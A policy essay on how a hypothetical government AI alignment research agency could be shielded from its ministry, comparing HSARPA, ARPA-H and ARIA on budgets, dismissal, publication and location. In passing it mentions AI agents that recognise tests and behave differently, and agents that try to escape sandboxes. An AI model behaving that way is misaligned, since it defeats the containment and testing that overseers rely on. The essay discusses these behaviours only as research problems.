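This objection is partly right. DARPA already wants containment systems that assume the AI agent inside "may not be inherently trustworthy", perhaps because it has learned goals its operators never intended. Almost anyone would call that an alignment problem, and a defence agency identified it without being forced to by an outside pressure group. HSARPA's riskier projects had no similar natural source of support.

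But "alignment" covers several kinds of work, and an operating unit would want some more than others. The table below puts questions from AI Forge's June guide in simpler words, and its last column gives examples of what a three-year programme might produce.

| Question | Kind of work | Possible result in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Can a sandbox limit what an AI agent does? | Containment | A tested sandbox that a ministry could install |
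| Can operators correct an agent while it runs? | Containment | A tool that withdraws an agent's permissions |
| Do test results predict behaviour in real use? | Testing | Better tests for current agents |
| Will a model keep the intended goal in a new situation? | Longer-range | Evidence from current models that may not apply to later ones |
| How can people judge work that exceeds their own expertise? | Longer-range | Trials on problems whose answers experts already know |

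(A sandbox is a closed computing environment that restricts what a program can reach.)

Operational units would favour the work in the first three rows, because they could use the results even if nobody ever explained why the agent had misbehaved. The work in the last two rows matters most if AI systems become much more capable than their supervisors, and a minister could reasonably ask why this year's budget should pay for it.

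The division is not clean, which strengthens the objection. DARPA warns that a capable agent can learn to recognise a test and behave differently in it. A team building a better test for a current agent could therefore end up studying deception, a central problem of longer-range research. Containment also makes that research safer, because scientists can let a model misbehave inside a good sandbox. A manager with enough freedom could start from a problem the ministry cares about and go well beyond it. The early HSARPA tried something similar with its air samplers for anthrax.

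However, a good sandbox could remove the ministry's reason to study why agents try to escape. Once the sandbox holds this year's agents securely, the operating unit has what it asked for and can leave that question to someone else. The next generation of agents might be able to get out, and by then the researchers who could have explained why agents try to may have spent three years improving the sandbox.

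Demand driven by incidents is also likely to fall when the incidents stop. Long-range research needs money in quiet years too, including those that are quiet only because containment is working. The S&T Directorate's portfolio for emerging threats shrank after 2004 while support to the components grew, probably because no component asked for research on dangers nobody had seen yet.

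## Which rules could protect such an agency from its ministry?

The most useful rules would give a hypothetical alignment agency money in its own name and let its director start programmes without the ministry's approval. Rules about offices, staff and reporting lines would help less. A minister could get round any of these rules, so their value depends partly on how much trouble and publicity that would cause.

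The table lists eight possible safeguards and shows how far HSARPA and ARPA-H had them.

| Safeguard | HSARPA | ARPA-H |
|---|---|---|
| Director answers to the minister | No, to an under secretary | Yes |
| Ring-fenced budget | Only a line in its parent's budget, for a few years | Yes |
| Fixed share for long-range work | No | No |
| Its own hiring and contracting powers | Special hiring powers, which the secretary held | Yes |
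| Separate site | Not in its law | Yes |
| Fixed term with limits on dismissal | Neither | A term without the limits |
| Right to publish | A general preference for unclassified research | Partial |
| Power to move the agency elsewhere | No | Once, for 30 days in 2022 |

### A director who answers to the minister

If the director answers to the minister, no official in between can turn the agency into something else, as two under secretaries did with HSARPA. The director can also make the case for a programme directly to the person who sets the ministry's priorities. But ministers have little time for research, and a director whose main ally is a politician has to build support again when that politician leaves.

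This rule does not protect the agency from the minister, who could bring operational demands to the director in person. A minister who found the agency a nuisance could also tell the director to deal with a deputy instead, without changing the legal reporting line.

It would help more if the law also gave the director the final decision on programmes. ARPA-H's director has that power under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, whereas HSARPA's director needed approval from superiors. The alignment agency's director could then refuse a security minister's request for a programme on protecting the ministry's own AI systems, though the minister could still try to replace the director.

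### Limits on dismissal

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* lets the homeland security secretary appoint HSARPA's director and sets no term. ARPA-H's director has a four-year term, but Wegrzyn lost the job before hers ended.

The UK's ARPA, ARIA, has stronger protection on paper. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* made it a statutory body, a legal person separate from any ministry, although the science ministry funds it. Under the act, the chief executive can serve at most two fixed terms of up to five years each. The minister can remove the chief executive only if the minister thinks it "necessary or expedient" for national security.

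This rule would protect an alignment agency much less than it protects ARIA. ARIA's programmes cover subjects such as mitochondria and endangered species, where a minister usually couldn't cite national security credibly. In a security ministry, a minister could cite it in almost any disagreement over AI. The alignment agency's law would need narrower grounds, such as misconduct or inability to do the job.

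ARIA's rule also leaves the minister an indirect way to influence who runs the agency. The minister can dismiss the chair of its board on any ground the minister considers appropriate, and the chair appoints every chief executive after the first. A minister could therefore replace the chair with someone more compliant and wait for the chief executive's term to end.

Strong protection makes a bad director hard to remove, which is a serious drawback because an ARPA depends on a few people's judgement. In the US, Congress may not be able to offer such protection, because the Supreme Court has struck down similar limits for agencies with a single head. A weaker rule might survive a legal challenge, such as requiring the minister to send the legislature written reasons a month before a dismissal takes effect. This would give the director's supporters time to object, though a determined minister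 could still go ahead with the dismissal.

### A ring-fenced budget

A ring-fenced budget would stop the ministry from spending the agency's money on other work. In a security ministry this is a serious drawback, because the minister could not use the money in an emergency.

The simplest way round a protected budget is to ask for less money the next year, as the White House did with ARPA-H. A ministry could also charge the agency high prices for computing and buildings, or give it tasks to pay for out of its own budget. The money would still be in the agency's name, but its managers would have less to spend on their own programmes.

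Separate legal status does not solve this problem. The Act says only that the minister "may" make grants to ARIA, with conditions if the minister wishes, so it does not guarantee ARIA any money. The science ministry also reviews every year how much ARIA can spend without asking permission, according to DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), in which the ministry and ARIA set out how they will work together. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.)

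An ARPA also needs to keep the money it has not yet spent. In the year to March 2026 ARIA spent £152.3 million of the £183.9 million it was allowed, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). ARIA says it does not try to spend up to the limit, because it moves or stops funding as results come in. An ARPA should work this way, but a minister short of money could easily conclude that the agency did not need the other £32 million. In 2007 Congress took back $126 million from HSARPA's parent directorate after the directorate had been slow to spend.

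The ARPA-H law authorised money that would remain available until the agency spent it. But the $1.5 billion Congress provided for 2023 was available only until the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service. An alignment agency with a deadline like that might fund a mediocre project in the last few months to avoid losing the money.

### A fixed share for long-range work

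Even with a ring-fenced budget, the ministry could fill the agency with short-term projects. To limit this, the law could reserve a share of the money for long-range work. Neither American agency had such a rule. HSARPA's law reserved a share of its fund for coastal surveillance, which had nearly the opposite effect. ARPA-H's two-thirds rule for research and development applies to the number of programme offices, not to spending, and a six-month project can count as research and development.

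An example with an imaginary agency and budget, but the cost of a real programme, shows how much the share matters. ARPA-H has promised up to $160 million over five years, an average of up to $32 million a year, to seven teams in its THRIVE programme, which aims to develop gene-editing treatments for children with rare diseases. Each team's money depends on meeting milestones. The teams must show in the first year that their editing methods can produce several drugs, and must have begun human trials by the third.

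Suppose an alignment agency has $200 million a year. It could carry six programmes of THRIVE's size for $192 million, with $8 million left for salaries and everything else. (Five is more realistic. ARIA spends about 16 percent of its money on staff and running costs, and the same proportion here would leave $168 million for research.)

Now suppose urgent requests take up 90 percent of the budget. The remaining $20 million a year is $12 million less than one large programme needs. If the agency saved the money, it would take eight years to collect $160 million, and most of its managers would have left by then.

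A rule reserving at least half of the budget for long-range work would provide $100 million, enough for three large programmes. But suppose the minister wants two programmes to build better sandboxes for the AI agents the ministry already uses, and officials label them "long-range containment research". The two programmes would cost $64 million, leaving $36 million, enough for one programme that really is long-range.

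| Invented case, $200 million a year | Money labelled long-range | Large long-range programmes |
|---|---|---|
| No floor, and 10 percent left over | $20 million | None |
| 50 percent floor, applied honestly | $100 million | Three |
| 50 percent floor, with two sandbox programmes relabelled | $100 million | One |

In the last case the agency would still report that half its budget went to long-range research. The true figure would be 16 percent.

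THRIVE is an expensive programme, so the example may make the 10 percent case look a little worse than it is. Wegrzyn expected most ARPA-H programmes to cost $50 million to $100 million. Over five years that is $10 million to $20 million a year, so the leftover $20 million could fund one or two of them. Alignment programmes might cost less because they need no clinical trials, although computing can be expensive. But one or two programmes are still too few for research that usually fails. If each had a one in ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 10 to 19 percent. With $100 million a year the agency could fund five to ten, raising the chance to between 41 and 65 percent.

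Relabelling near-term work as long-range is hard to prevent because officials would not have to lie. A sandbox programme, for example, might well lead to a discovery about why AI agents try to escape. The law could say that a programme does not count as long-range if an operating unit has agreed to take its product within three years. That test is easy to check, but it would give managers a reason to avoid the people who might use their work. A panel from outside the ministry, which the minister should not choose, could instead classify each programme and publish its reasons, but this would be slower.

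A floor could also make the agency fund weak long-range ideas in a year when good ones are scarce. Measuring the share over three or four years would reduce that risk, but it would also let a minister stay below the floor for longer without breaking the rule.

### Hiring and contracting powers

If the agency had its own hiring and contracting powers, it would not have to wait for the ministry's personnel and contracts offices. But it would need more staff, a noticeable expense for a small body. ARIA had 86 staff in March 2026 and also paid outside companies to run some of its operations.

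The most obvious way for a security ministry to get round these powers is to delay security clearances. A director might be free to choose a researcher but still wait a year for the ministry to clear them. The law could let people start on unclassified research without a clearance, which would probably cover most of the staff an alignment agency needs. A ministry can also constrain hiring by controlling pay. ARIA appoints its own staff, but it needs the minister's consent for what it pays them.

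The ministry could also lend people to the agency. ARPA-H's director may take staff from other agencies, including members of the uniformed services, for up to three years and sometimes at no charge. A short-staffed alignment agency might welcome free analysts from the ministry's operating units, but those analysts would expect to return to their old jobs, so they would have good reason to favour projects their units wanted.

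### A separate site

A separate site is probably the weakest of the eight safeguards. It makes casual requests and shared habits less likely, but a minister can get round it by telephoning the agency or posting liaison officers there. It could also be expensive if the agency needed its own secure rooms and computers for classified work. Distance is not always an advantage, since ARPA-E seems to have benefited from being close to the energy secretary.

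### A right to publish

An alignment agency needs a right to publish more than HSARPA did, because its research is of little use to AI companies that cannot read it. The Department of Homeland Security must keep the research it funds unclassified "to the greatest extent practicable", but the department decides what is practicable. ARPA-H's managers must publish the goals and milestones of their programmes, and its director can testify to Congress without having the testimony cleared first, but neither rule gives ARPA-H a general right to publish its results.

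ARIA has a broader promise in its framework agreement, which gives it control over the timing and content of its announcements and rules out political interference with them. But the agreement says it conveys no legal powers, and the two sides were due to review it by January 2026. A new government could ask for different terms.

The main danger of a strong right to publish is that the agency might release something harmful, such as the details of how an AI agent broke out of a secure system. The ministry might also stop sharing secrets with an agency that publishes freely. So the ministry needs some power to object, but it could abuse that power by classifying a whole programme on the day it starts or by taking months to review each paper.

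A deadline would deal with the slow reviews by letting the agency publish if the ministry had not objected in writing within, say, 30 days. A public count of the objections would also help. ARPA-H's law sets a small precedent by requiring the agency's director to report to congressional committees how many times the health secretary has withheld something under the law's protection for trade secrets and confidential information. A jump from two cases to forty would prompt questions, even though the count does not reveal what the secretary withheld.

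### A power to move the agency

If a ministry stifled the agency despite all these rules, a government could move it to another ministry. In 2022 the health secretary briefly had the power to move ARPA-H, but only within his own department.

If the security minister held the power to move the agency, it would be a threat, since the minister could send a troublesome agency to an obscure part of the ministry. It would make more sense for the head of government to hold the power, with the legislature's approval. Even then, a move would disrupt computing, clearances and contracts for months, and good researchers might leave before it was over. A minister could also make the move pointless by keeping the agency's best staff or its data.

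The minister can propose to dissolve ARIA and transfer its property to anyone, including the minister, but only from February 2032, ten years after the Act. The minister must first consult ARIA, and both Houses of Parliament must vote in favour. The same rule could apply to moving an alignment agency or merging it with another body. Such a rule would have forced an official who wanted to reshape HSARPA to explain the plan in public.

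### Four possible homes

These safeguards would help more in some parts of government than in others. The table compares four places where the hypothetical agency could sit, each with its closest example.

| Home | Nearest example | Who could redirect it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A security ministry's research directorate | HSARPA | The directorate's head or the minister | Daily contact with users | An official below the minister can change its role |
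| A unit answering directly to the security minister | The former US nuclear detection office | The minister | A powerful ally in the ministry | The next minister may not care |
| A science ministry | The UK's AI Security Institute | The science minister | Easier to publish and to hire from abroad | Less influence over the security services |
| A separate statutory body | ARIA | Its board, or a minister citing national security | Chooses its own programmes | Has to find its own users |

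An agency inside a research directorate would need nearly all of the safeguards, because it would sit below two layers of officials with urgent work to do. Having it report directly to the minister would remove one layer. The nuclear detection office reported directly to the head of its department, but the department still merged it into another office.

A science ministry has no border force or army making demands on it, and long-range research is part of its normal work. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the largest public research funder under the British science ministry, plans to spend almost half its budget on curiosity-driven research, according to techUK's *UKRI publishes its new five-year strategy*. An alignment agency would want a similar share. But the rest is for work with more immediate results, and UKRI will design part of that work with the government.

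A science ministry would not necessarily take more risks either. The National Audit Office, the UK government's auditor, told UKRI in *Well managed risk taking key to boosting pioneering research and innovation* to strengthen its approach to taking bolder decisions. It also wanted the ministry to simplify how the government tells UKRI its priorities. Critics of NIH also complained that it was too cautious, so an alignment agency in a science ministry might need protection from peer review more than from operational demand.

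An agency in a civilian ministry can still receive security money. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) lists £120 million for the AI Security Institute alongside the British government's new spending on cyber defence and biosecurity.

ARIA is the most independent of the four. Its board sets the general direction, programme directors design the programmes, and the framework agreement lets ARIA, not ministers, choose which programmes to run. The Treasury had to approve only one business case for ARIA's first several years of funding. This freedom has been useful in AI safety. During 2025–26 ARIA changed parts of its Safeguarded AI programme to put more effort into technical foundations and tools. It gave the speed of AI progress as a reason for revising its AI programmes, and there is no sign that a minister asked for the change.

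But ARIA is only a few years old, and so far its ministers have supported it. The government increased its funding in 2025 and reappointed its chair, Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI. Nobody knows how well its safeguards would work against a minister who wanted to use it for something else.

### The risk that nobody uses the results

One objection is that a strongly protected agency may produce research its ministry never uses. The stealth aircraft needed a senior official to bargain with the Air Force, and an agency that had spent years refusing its ministry's requests might not find such an ally.

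ARIA has had to work hard on this problem. It pays outside organisations to help its researchers find engineers, investors and customers. One of them has supported 86 scientists and engineers, who have started 26 companies and raised over £7.5 million. ARIA was also recruiting a chief translation officer in 2026 to get its results into use. These are ARIA's own figures, and they don't show that the companies' technology is widely used. But they suggest that a separate body can look for users without a ministry telling it what to make.

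The objection is more serious for some kinds of alignment research than for others. AI companies would be the main users of a better training method, and most of them are outside any ministry, so a separate agency would lose little. But the developers of a tool for controlling the ministry's own AI agents would need to know how those agents work and what they do. An agreement to share information could help, like the one ARIA signed with the UK's AI safety institute in July 2025. ARPA-H said that from the start of each programme it would involve the organisations that could adopt a project's results.

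HSARPA also shows that closeness is no guarantee, since its users were in the same department and adopted little of its work.

### Democratic control

The other objection is harder to answer. Every rule that keeps a bad minister out of the agency's decisions also excludes a good one. Voters can remove a minister who wastes money or ignores an urgent danger, but they cannot directly remove the director of an independent agency.

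ARIA has already faced criticism of this kind. Amin and Wichers reported in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that some of the money went to companies that had set up their British branches only days or weeks before. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, said it was unclear how this met ARIA's legal duty to consider the benefit to the UK. ARIA replied that over 80 percent of its funding went to teams based in the UK and that its contracts ensured benefits returned there. Its accounts for 2025–26 put the share outside the UK at 14.6 percent, which is consistent with the 80 percent figure, but it is unclear whether a new British branch of an American company counts as British in these figures.

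ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, but it publishes the names of those it funds, except where national security is at stake. The public auditor checks its accounts, the minister must present its annual report to Parliament, and MPs can call its chief executive to answer questions about its spending. Parliament can therefore find out a fair amount about what ARIA has done, but usually after ARIA has spent the money.

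This would not be enough for an alignment agency. Some of its research, such as training AI models to misbehave, could be dangerous, and an elected minister should be able to stop it. The law could let the minister halt a programme on stated safety grounds, but require the minister to tell the legislature and leave the money with the director, who would choose what to fund instead.

ARIA's Act gives ministers a much broader power. They can direct ARIA to do anything within its functions if they consider it necessary or expedient for national security, and the Act does not require them to publish the direction. A security minister with the same power over an alignment agency could order it to spend a year testing the ministry's own AI agents, and few outsiders would know.
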